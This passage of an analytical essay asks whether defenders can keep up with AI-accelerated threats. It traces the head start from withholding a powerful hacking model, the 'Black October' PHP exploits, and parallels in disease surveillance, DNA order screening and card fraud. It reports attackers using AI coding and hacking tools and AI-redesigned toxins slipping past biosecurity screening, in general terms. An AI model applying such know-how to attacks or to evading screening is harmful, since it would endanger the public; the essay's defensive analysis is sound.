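The head start was shortest against people who could use commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came out in April and scored close to an early version of Mythos Preview on several hacking tests. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend, less than half the lead of the Mythos Preview version that the Glasswing partners received. Skeptics pointed out that its launch had not led to a catastrophe, but OpenAI could monitor its customers and cut them off, so this is weak evidence of what would happen with an open-weight model.

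Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, on June 9. Two weeks later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how to release it and another new model, Fable 5. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Uren argued that trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing systems instead.

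On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of its weights by two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access in the meantime, under controlled conditions. Z.ai copied the idea behind Glasswing, but with a much shorter delay.

If GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview, the head start over attackers who depended on open-weight models lasted about 20 weeks, from April 7 to late August. The evidence that it was as good is mixed. GLM-5.3 did very well on CyberGym, but Epoch AI considered that test essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already scored near the maximum. In Barry's broader comparison, GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The head start therefore lasted at least 20 weeks, and the forecast of November or sooner looks reasonable.

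Twenty weeks is more than three times the 43 days that organizations typically took to install patches in Verizon's data. That was enough time to install many of the available patches, but most of the patches for open-source software did not exist yet.

Restrictions also kept useful tools from some defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, safeguards kept it from using leading American models for the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Anthropic had a program that lifted some safeguards for verified security professionals, but a victim may not have time to apply during an attack.

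Businesses outside Glasswing responded to the warning. Alspach (2026) interviewed security consultants in early October for *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*. Jason Lewkowicz of Accenture said that about 80% of his early conversations with clients had been about patching faster, but that by October about 80% were about rethinking the whole approach, for instance by working out which flaws an attacker could reach. Progress varied widely, and many businesses still faced the old obstacles to installing fixes. The consultants sell this kind of advice, so they may have overstated the change.

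### Black October

Two weeks later, researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could use the pair, which became known as PHP2Shell, to run code on a web server without logging in. Versions as far back as PHP 5.4, released in 2012, were vulnerable. Critical flaws in GitLab, a platform where companies store and build their software, became public around the same time, and people online began to talk of "Black October".

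Information about the PHP flaws leaked before the patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit them came on October 17, four days before the patch. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) reports that OffSeq's honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers, received suspicious requests about 16 hours before the patch. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) gives precise times for October 21, the day of the patch.

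| Time on October 21 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:13 | CrowdSec's filter against the attack is running |
| 10:37 | The filter blocks an attack |
| 13:34 | Official records of the two flaws appear |
| 14:00 | PHP releases its patch |

The filter recognized requests that tried to exploit the flaws and blocked them before they reached PHP. The flaws remained on the server, but CrowdSec could protect many customers at once without waiting for each to install anything. That morning, its customers were better protected than even careful website owners who were waiting for the official patch.

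Attackers acted quickly once the flaws were public. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. In Japan, banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution.

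Almost all the attempts seem to have failed. German, Dutch and Japanese officials told reporters on October 22 that they had not seen a successful attack. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit". His agency had taken part in planning before the patch came out and had expected attackers to move much faster.

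The flaws were hard but not impossible to exploit. A team at the startup Tolmo built a working exploit in less than a day. Trail of Bits also had one, which it did not release. Its chief executive described it as "production-grade", meaning that it worked on servers with ordinary settings. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on honeypots he had set up to make the attack easier, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

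Investigators had difficulty establishing the damage. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell on October 23, then withdrew the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. By October 26, honeypots run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, but nobody had found mass exploitation. The security practitioner Sanabria wrote that day that defenders had "lucked out" so far because the flaws were so tricky.

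The clearest case of real damage emerged on October 28. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) described an attack discovered by the Israeli security company Dream, which suspected the attackers of links to China. The attackers found about 19,000 firewalls of one make on the internet, narrowed these down to 240 in four countries that ran a suitable version of PHP, and gained full control of 25. Three of the 25 belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the attackers then stole login details.

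To gain full control, the attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the Linux operating system that had been public since May. The firewalls were still vulnerable to it five months later. Their owners probably could not fix either flaw alone, because the manufacturer supplies the software as a single package.

AI seems to have helped with this attack. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attackers' machines, along with an AI hacking tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had written parts of them. This doesn't show that the attackers would have failed without AI. These tools were all widely available, so withholding Mythos Preview would not have stopped the attackers from getting them.

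The confirmed damage from PHP2Shell, 25 compromised servers, was small compared with that from the cPanel attacks in April. Shadowserver estimated that 44,000 servers had been compromised in those attacks by counting the cPanel machines that were attacking its honeypots. Help Net Security's *Multiple threat actors actively exploit cPanel vulnerability (CVE-2026-41940)* reported that the number had fallen to 3,540 within days. The cPanel flaw got much less attention than PHP2Shell but did far more measurable harm, apparently because it was easier to exploit. The PHP2Shell count is only a minimum, however, because spies try not to be noticed and many companies never report break-ins.

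In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another PHP flaw had reopened the route closed by the October patch, so every owner who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Some people had expected far worse if Mythos Preview got out. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Mowshowitz predicted that attackers would have access to previously unknown flaws in almost all software, and wrote "It would be chaos." Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe."

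The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed. A few weeks before the October disclosures, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends instead of a sudden break. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos Preview, had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

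By October 30, Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he said he still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it worked. He thought "fine" was a suitable word for people who already expected a difficult period but understated the problem for everyone else. Wiblin also became less certain, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50.

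Lambert's comparison has a weakness that his later post did not resolve. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent 20 weeks looking for flaws with Mythos Preview. By then, Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, and other partners had worked on software that billions of people use. A release in April would have given attackers the same model before any of that work. A quiet September therefore fits both Lambert's view and the view that the head start prevented a disaster. One month is also a short test, because the median known attack comes 80 days after a flaw is published.

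But the open-source figures support Lambert. When GLM-5.3 became public, maintainers had fixed at most a few hundred of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found in their projects. The head start can't have protected the rest, yet attackers did not exploit them on a large scale in the following weeks. Perhaps GLM-5.3 wasn't good enough to find them, most were too minor to be worth attacking, or criminals were slow to adopt the new model. If the first explanation is right, the real test will come when a more capable model becomes public.

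PHP2Shell suggests another reason the predictions of chaos may have been too strong. Government experts who knew about the flaws in advance still overestimated how quickly attackers would use them. A list of thousands of flaws is less dangerous if many of them are as hard to turn into a reliable attack as these were. But Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in building exploits, so an early public release might have removed the obstacle that helped defenders in October.

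The number of attacks that Glasswing prevented is unknown, and could be very large or close to zero, because nobody can observe what would have happened after an open release in April. The case is better evidence about what defenders can do with extra time. Companies with their own engineers fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks, while volunteers who received free reports from one of the best hacking models asked to receive fewer.

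## Disease surveillance and drug resistance

Public health departments have dealt with changing threats for much longer than software companies have. Viruses and bacteria mutate, and mutations that help them spread or survive a drug tend to become more common. The comparison with hackers is loose, because pathogens can't plan or study a patch on the day it comes out. But health officials, like software companies, have to notice a threat, decide what to do, make a remedy and get it to everyone who needs it, and researchers have timed several of these steps.

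### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

Chan and colleagues (2010) examined 281 outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) had verified between 1996 and 2009. For each one, they worked out when the first patient fell ill, when somebody recognized the outbreak and when the public heard about it. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) added 66 outbreaks from the next five years, using the same method.

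In the original study, the median outbreak took 23 days to discover and 32 days to become public. Discovery got faster by an average of 7.3% a year and public reporting by 6.2%. Over the longer period to 2014, the average annual gains were 5.5% and 2.5%, so progress had slowed. Part of the slowdown may come from the method, because Kluberg and colleagues also searched the internet for missing dates. This could have turned up earlier first cases and made recent delays look longer.

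At an improvement of 5.5% a year, the time to discover an outbreak halves in about 13 years. At 2.5%, the time to tell the public halves in about 28 years. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI can complete doubled every 4.7 months. Delays and task lengths measure different things, but defenders who take more than a decade to halve their delays can keep up only with a threat that also changes slowly.

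The longest delays shrank more than the average delay. Before 2007, about 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and after 2007 none did. The best-known late report was of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). China told the WHO about the outbreak on February 11, 2003, and later acknowledged that it had begun 87 days before that, on November 16. The disease went on to reach 29 countries and infect more than 8,000 people, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

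After SARS, WHO members agreed on stricter reporting rules, which took effect in June 2007. Outbreaks were discovered much faster after that date. But when Kluberg and colleagues tried other dividing dates, they found the sharpest improvement in 2005, two years before the rules applied. Fear caused by SARS and the spread of the internet may therefore have mattered more than the rules. The time to public reporting did not change significantly, perhaps because a government that knows about an outbreak can still choose not to report it.

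All of these outbreaks appeared in the WHO's own news reports, so the record leaves out any that nobody noticed. Discovery times also differed widely by region, with a median of 27 days in Africa and 5 in the Western Pacific.

Faster discovery also has limits. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a retrospective analysis of the 2009 influenza pandemic, concluded that the global alert could have come about a week sooner, around April 18, if laboratories had tested the first Californian samples more urgently. By then, the virus had already spread throughout Mexico and the United States, so the earlier alert would probably not have contained it.

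### Seven days, one day, seven days

In 2021, public health researchers proposed the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks. The target is for health workers to detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, report it to the responsible authority within one day and complete seven early responses within another seven days. The responses include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and starting infection control in hospitals.

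In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials in each country chose events that had usable records and represented the country's risks, so the sample was not random. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that Thailand later assessed every event that met its national criteria.

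| | Five countries, 2018–2022 | Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Events assessed | 41 | 1,435 |
| Detected within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Reported within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response complete within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 50% |

The two columns compare different countries and different kinds of sample, so they don't show that the world improved between them.

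In Thailand, officials met each of the three targets in at least 73% of events but all three in only half, because failures accumulate over a sequence of steps.

In the five-country study, officials began at least one of the seven responses within a day in 80% of events but completed all seven within a week in only 49%. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, and the most common obstacle to response was difficulty getting money and supplies.

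The slowest responses were to measles, polio and yellow fever, for which vaccines have existed for decades. None of the ten events involving these diseases met the full target, and the median response took 31 days. The median response to viral hemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, took three days, and six of the 11 events met the full target. These samples are small, but Thailand's results show a similar pattern. Officials there responded on time to 99% of events involving diseases classed as dangerous, even though they detected a smaller share of these on time than of events in general. The speed of a response may depend more on how alarming the disease is than on whether a remedy exists.

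Sorting real threats from false alarms is also a large part of the work. In South Sudan, people raised 414,057 alerts after August 2023, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*. Officials verified about 29,000 of them (7%) and confirmed nine outbreaks. Open-source maintainers who must read thousands of AI-written bug reports face a similar problem, although a far larger share of the reports that Anthropic checked turned out to be real.

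### Influenza, a defense that never stops

Influenza is a good example of public health keeping pace with gradual change. The virus mutates constantly, so immunity from an old infection or vaccine gradually becomes less effective against it. Laboratories in about 130 countries test patient samples all year and send some to a few central laboratories, which check how well the current vaccine matches the circulating viruses. WHO experts use the results to choose vaccine strains each February for the northern winter and each September for the southern one. Manufacturers then need about six months to produce the doses, most of which they still make from virus grown in hens' eggs.

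This network took a long time to build. China went from 63 influenza laboratories and 197 reporting hospitals in 2005 to 441 laboratories and 556 hospitals four years later, according to *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*.

The match between the vaccine and the circulating strains is often mediocre. Since 2004, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has estimated that vaccination cut the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 10% to 60%, depending on the year. The figure was 19% in 2014–15 because the main strain had changed after experts chose the strains for the vaccine. In 2025, a new H3N2 variant also spread months after the experts had made their choice in February. By early British estimates, the vaccine still prevented 70% to 75% of hospital visits for flu among children and 30% to 40% among adults.

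Even when experts correctly forecast which flu strain will spread, manufacturers may be unable to make a vaccine against it. In early 2003, experts saw a new strain, known as Fujian, beginning to spread. Nobody had a suitable version of it that grew in eggs, so they kept the old strain in the vaccine, and Fujian dominated the following winter.

In 2009, the same system had to respond to a large change, a pandemic virus so different from recent strains that most younger people had little immunity to it. Scientists identified the virus in April, and manufacturers delivered the first American doses in early October, about as quickly as they make a seasonal vaccine. But the US epidemic peaked later that month, before most people could get a dose.

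This supports gradualism. The defenders worked at about the same speed in both situations, and small changes did less damage because old immunity still gave partial protection while the defenders caught up. But influenza also changes at a fairly steady pace. If that pace doubled every year, the six months needed to manufacture a vaccine would soon be too long, even if each step were still small.

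### A genome in days and a test in weeks

The first stage of the response to COVID-19 was fast by past standards. Chinese officials announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, about three weeks after the first known patient fell ill, although the virus had probably been spreading for longer. Scientists published its genome on January 11. A laboratory in Berlin used the genetic data to design a test within days.

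The United States lost its early lead at the next step. The CDC designed its own test and began sending kits to state laboratories in early February. Within days, many laboratories reported that one component gave unreliable results. The CDC did not tell them to go ahead without that component until February 26, and regulators waited until February 29 to let other laboratories use their own tests without prior approval. If infections doubled every three days, as they did in many places before restrictions, a three-week delay allowed a 128-fold increase.

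South Korea approved a commercial test on February 4 and was testing more than 10,000 people a day by the end of the month. After a related virus, MERS, infected 186 people there and killed 38 in 2015, the government had changed the law so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency. The United States had seen only two MERS cases, both in 2014, and made no comparable change. Gradualists hope that a limited disaster will prepare a country for a worse one, as it did in South Korea, but the preparation happened mainly where people had been hurt.

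The vaccines were also designed much faster than they were delivered. Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of theirs on January 13, two days after the genome came out. US regulators authorized it on December 18, after the trials and the first stages of manufacturing, and most of the world's population waited well into 2021 or later for a dose. Design took only two of the 342 days between the genome's release and authorization, so a faster way to design vaccines, including one that uses AI, could have saved almost none of that time. This was still the fastest vaccine development in history, and it relied on years of earlier research on coronaviruses.

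The failures of monitoring were still under discussion six years later. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat the pandemic as a stress test of existing systems and call for monitoring built for "continuous readiness".

### Bird flu in an unexpected animal

H5N1 bird flu had worried health officials since 1997, when it killed six people in Hong Kong. American authorities had long monitored poultry for it, but nobody routinely checked cows.

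Genetic evidence suggests that the virus passed from birds to dairy cattle in late 2023. In early 2024, veterinarians in Texas noticed that cows were eating less and giving thick, discolored milk. Farm cats that drank the milk died. A veterinarian sent samples to a laboratory in Iowa, and the US Department of Agriculture confirmed the virus on March 25, roughly four months after it entered the herds. That delay is several times the median in Kluberg and colleagues' record of human outbreaks.

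The response was also slow. In late April, the department began requiring farmers to test milking cows before moving them to another state, but it did not order nationwide milk testing until December. Farmers had little to gain from a positive test, and some refused to let investigators onto their land. By the middle of 2025, the virus had reached more than 1,000 herds in 17 states. About 70 people in the United States had caught H5N1 since the start of 2024, most of them workers on dairy or poultry farms, and one had died. The virus was not known to have spread from person to person, which was due to luck rather than the response.

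This case weakens the claim that each step reveals the next danger, because surveillance for a known threat can miss it when it appears somewhere new. Officials had 27 years of warning about the virus but almost none that it would appear in this animal.

### What sewage can reveal

Testing sewage avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rely on a doctor or farmer suspecting the right disease. Researchers who later examined stored wastewater from Texas found H5N1 in samples from early March 2024, before the Department of Agriculture confirmed it in cattle. Most routine tests at the time could detect influenza A but could not tell H5N1 from ordinary winter flu. Reading the genetic material in a sample can pick up things nobody thought to look for, though it costs more and can miss rare viruses.

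London had the clearest success. Between February and June 2022, British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in the city's sewage, and genetic differences between samples suggested that the virus was spreading among people. In August, the government offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in London aged one to nine. Doctors found no cases of paralysis before or after the offer. The city had a mild early sign, officials watching for it, and a vaccine that clinics were ready to give.

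Governments have moved in different directions since then. The CDC set up a national wastewater program in 2020 and was spending about $125 million a year on it by 2025. The Trump administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting that to $25 million. In January 2026, the United States also left the WHO, which coordinates the choice of flu strains and had long relied on the CDC for one of its central laboratories. The European Union is expanding its monitoring through a revised law on urban wastewater, in force since January 2025, that requires testing for antibiotic resistance in larger towns and cities. Member states have until July 2027 to write it into national law.

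Disease surveillance is easy to cut because it produces no visible results in a good year. It is also slow to restart, since a laboratory needs trained staff and several seasons of ordinary results before it can recognize an unusual one.

### Eighty years of warning about antibiotics

Antibiotic resistance is the strongest case against relying on gradual change alone, because defenders had a clear warning and plenty of time. An antibiotic kills the bacteria it works on and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. In 1940, before doctors widely used penicillin, scientists described an enzyme that let bacteria destroy it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use would breed resistant microbes. Around 1960, British doctors began using methicillin, which was designed to work where penicillin failed, and researchers reported bacteria resistant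 to it in 1961.

For a few decades, new antibiotics arrived fast enough to make up for resistance to older ones. Scientists discovered most of the classes now in use between the 1940s and the 1960s, and few new classes have reached patients since. Resistance kept growing even though people could see it happening. A large international study estimated that resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. In October 2025, the WHO reported that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to standard treatment in 2023. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations the WHO tracked.

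The supply of new drugs was shrinking at the same time. The WHO counted 97 antibacterial medicines in clinical trials in 2023 and 90 in 2025. It considered only 15 of the 90 innovative, and only five worked against any of the bacteria it ranked as most dangerous.

New gonorrhea treatments arrived in time to keep up with drug resistance, but only narrowly. Because of resistance, American health officials stopped recommending one major group of antibiotics for the disease in 2007 and the last reliable pill in 2012, leaving doctors with one recommended drug, given by injection. US regulators approved two new oral drugs 13 years later, in December 2025, when the injection was still curing most patients.

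The danger of drug resistance became visible, people recognized it, and lessons from older drugs carried over to newer ones, as the gradualist argument requires. The argument still failed because too few of those who could develop a remedy had a reason to. A company earns little from a new antibiotic that doctors sensibly hold in reserve, and at least one, Achaogen, went bankrupt within a year of getting a drug approved.

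Resistance is also hard to beat scientifically, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Drug companies screened large numbers of chemicals in the 1990s and 2000s and found very few that could get into the toughest bacteria and stay there. More time would not necessarily have solved that problem.

In some places, defenders caught up without new drugs. English hospitals had to report every bloodstream infection with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) from 2001, and in 2004 the government told them to halve the number by 2008. Annual cases fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to fewer than 3,000 in 2008–09. Staff cleaned their hands and equipment more carefully and tested patients on arrival. The dominant strains may also have been declining for other reasons, so the target probably doesn't account for the whole fall. But MRSA had been a known problem for 40 years, and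 cases fell rapidly only after managers were held accountable for meeting a target.

### Screening orders for DNA

The connection to AI here is through companies that make DNA to order. A laboratory sends a company the sequence it wants, and the company can check the order against sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins before making it. This check is one of the few chances to stop a harmful design on a computer from becoming a physical substance.

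*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether biosecurity screening software would recognize harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the altered ones, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the detection rate fell to zero for some variants of one toxin.

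Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says that the researchers worked privately with screening companies for ten months on a fix before they published. The updated software caught about 97% of the altered proteins that were most likely to work. The team worked only in computer simulations, so nobody knows how many of the proteins it missed would have been harmful.

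This was a good result for defenders, but they had no buffer. The design tools were already open source when the test began, so anyone could have used them during the ten months. The defenders were safe, as far as anyone knows, because no capable attacker had tried. The fix is a filter, so it will need updating as design tools improve. If those tools improved as fast as AI hacking ability, they would become more than four times as capable during another ten-month repair.

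The law has changed more slowly than the software. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace US screening policy back to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and describe the steps that followed as reactive. Screening was voluntary for most of that time. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* notes that the federal government issued guidance only twice over a ten-year gap, with no binding way to enforce it.

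In 2024, the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding. The first requirements were due to start in April 2025 and stricter ones in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But in May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, explains in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

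Under the stricter new policy, laboratories with federal life-science funding must buy from approved suppliers, which have to verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Suppliers mostly vouched for themselves under the 2024 rules, but a federal agency will now test the screening software, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that the software has not cleared. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

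Buyers without federal money are exempt, and they carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. Two bills in Congress would cover every supplier. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to want the law, since they compete with companies that save money by not screening.

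Britain published guidance on screening synthetic nucleic acid orders for all suppliers and users in October 2024, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes, but following it is voluntary. The European Union had no common mandatory system as of July 2026, and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* found no binding worldwide standard. How carefully anyone checks an order can therefore depend more on where the customer places it than on what it contains.

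## Payment fraud and who bears the loss

A company that screens DNA orders pays for a check that mostly protects other people. Banks and shops face a similar problem with fraud checks, but their losses are easier to count. Regulators and card networks have also changed the rules several times, on known dates. Comparing fraud before and after a change is a natural experiment, though an imperfect one, because criminals and shoppers also change their habits for other reasons.

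### Chip cards in Britain

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless. British banks combined the chip with a four-digit PIN, so a thief with the real card would still need the number. The scheme started on January 1, 2005, and became compulsory in shops with the right equipment on February 14, 2006, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud, says APACS* (2006).

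The figures below come from the industry's trade bodies. Electronic Payments International, a trade magazine, published the losses for 2004 to 2008, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives the later losses. The first two rates are from Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls* (2007).

| Year | Online, phone and mail purchases | Counterfeit cards | Lost, stolen or intercepted cards | All card fraud | Fraud per £100 spent |
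|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £150.8m | £129.7m | £187.3m | £504.8m | 14.1p |
| 2006 | £212.7m | £98.6m | £83.9m | £427.0m | 9.5p |
| 2008 | £328.4m | £169.8m | £64.3m | £609.9m | 12p |
| 2016 | £432.3m | £36.9m | £108.8m | £618.1m | 8.4p |
| 2025 | £423.5m | £4.7m | £112.6m | £594.9m | 5.7p |

The PIN quickly reduced losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards, which fell by about two thirds between 2004 and 2008. Counterfeit fraud fell at first too, but by 2008 it was 31% higher than in 2004. British cards still had a magnetic stripe, so criminals copied the stripes in Britain and used the duplicates in countries whose machines could not read chips.

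Counterfeit fraud began its lasting decline only in 2009, and the industry credited the spread of chip terminals abroad, according to *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog run by security researchers at the University of Cambridge. PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* reports that losses had fallen to £47.6 million by 2010. British banks had installed their chip defense by 2006, but did not get its full benefit until other countries had installed it too.

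Criminals also turned to online and phone purchases, where nobody inserts a card. This is displacement, in which attackers move to a weaker target or method after defenders protect the first one. Between 2004 and 2008, losses from these remote purchases rose by £178 million, while losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by £123 million.

Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because people were shopping online more. Between 2001 and 2008, losses on remote purchases rose by 243% while online spending rose by 524%. Losses per pound spent online fell by about 45%, although this comparison is rough because the losses include phone and mail orders and the spending figure doesn't. The totals don't separate criminals who changed methods because of the chip from those who did so because more people were shopping online.

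Whether British defenders kept up over the whole period depends on the measure. Criminals stole 18% more through card fraud in 2025 than in 2004, before adjusting for inflation, but the loss per £100 spent fell by 60%. The number of defrauded cards has doubled since 2016, to 3.8 million, while the average loss has fallen.

### The American liability shift

The United States adopted chip cards later, and card networks led the change rather than the government. In 2011 and 2012, the networks announced that liability for some fraud would shift on October 1, 2015. According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, a shop without a chip reader would then have to pay for the resulting fraud if a customer presented a chip card. If both sides or neither side had adopted chips, the bank that issued the card would still pay. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks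 in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that shops pay through chargebacks, in which the issuing bank takes back the money for a disputed purchase.

The deadline sped up adoption. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that chip payments rose from 3.2% of in-person card spending in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
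|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.05bn | $2.62bn |
| All in-person card fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| Card fraud per $100 spent | 13.55 cents | 13.46 cents |

The change looks almost entirely like fraud moving from in-person to remote payments. In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, and the overall rate barely changed. But Gerdes and colleagues warned against reading much into two years of data, and later debit card figures fit this pattern less clearly.

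On the debit networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents by 2021. It was 8.0 cents in 2023, according to an update from the Kansas City Fed. In Australia and France, the rate was around 0.1 cents in 2021.

One likely reason is that American cards kept their magnetic stripes, and terminals read the stripe when the chip doesn't work. A criminal can therefore copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip. These networks also asked for a signature instead of a PIN, and stopped requiring the signature in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on the same networks almost tripled between 2015 and 2021.

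Displacement to online purchases was also weaker than the 2016 totals suggest. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no surge in the rate of remote debit fraud after 2015. On the same networks, the rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 in the two years before the shift and by less than 2 cents in the two years after. Hayashi suggests that criminals had less reason to move because in-person fraud was still fairly easy. American companies had also adopted better tools against online fraud by then than other countries had when they introduced chips. If the first explanation is right, displacement is strongest when a defense is effective.

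The change was also slow. Chips accounted for nearly 90% of in-person debit and credit card payments by 2022, about 11 years after the first announcement. The delay was expensive, but the chip was still hard to copy when it arrived. A defense that attackers could defeat within a few years would have been out of date before most shops had installed it.

### Two proofs of identity in Europe

European Union law now generally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The customer has to give at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

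The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, concluded that requiring extra proof was still effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, especially on cards. Fraud of all kinds made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024. A joint report from August 2024 found that card fraud rates were ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require the extra proof.

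Neither result comes from a randomized comparison. A payment to another continent differs from a local one in many ways besides authentication, and criminals may prefer foreign shops for other reasons. The tenfold difference therefore probably overstates the effect of the extra authentication.

Within Europe, the bias can instead make authentication look less effective than it is, because banks may skip extra authentication for payments that look safe. *The Joint EBA-ECB 2025 Payment Fraud Report*, by the compliance software vendor Silent Eight, says that authenticated transactions had higher fraud rates in some cases. This can happen even when the check works well. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments and asks for extra proof only on the 100 that look riskiest. Ten of those are fraudulent, and the check stops eight. Nine of the other 900 are fraudulent. Fraud then makes up about 2% of the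 authenticated payments that go through and 1% of the rest, although the check stopped 80% of the fraud it was used on.

A bank could measure the effect by skipping the check on a random sample of small payments and counting the additional fraud. Without such a test, the best evidence is that fraud has moved away from cards. Losses from fraudulent bank transfers in the area rose by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion, while card losses rose by 4%, to €1.3 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. The authorities also reported more cases in which criminals manipulate the person paying. In Britain, some criminals persuade cardholders to read out the one-time passcode meant to protect them.

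### Why it matters who pays

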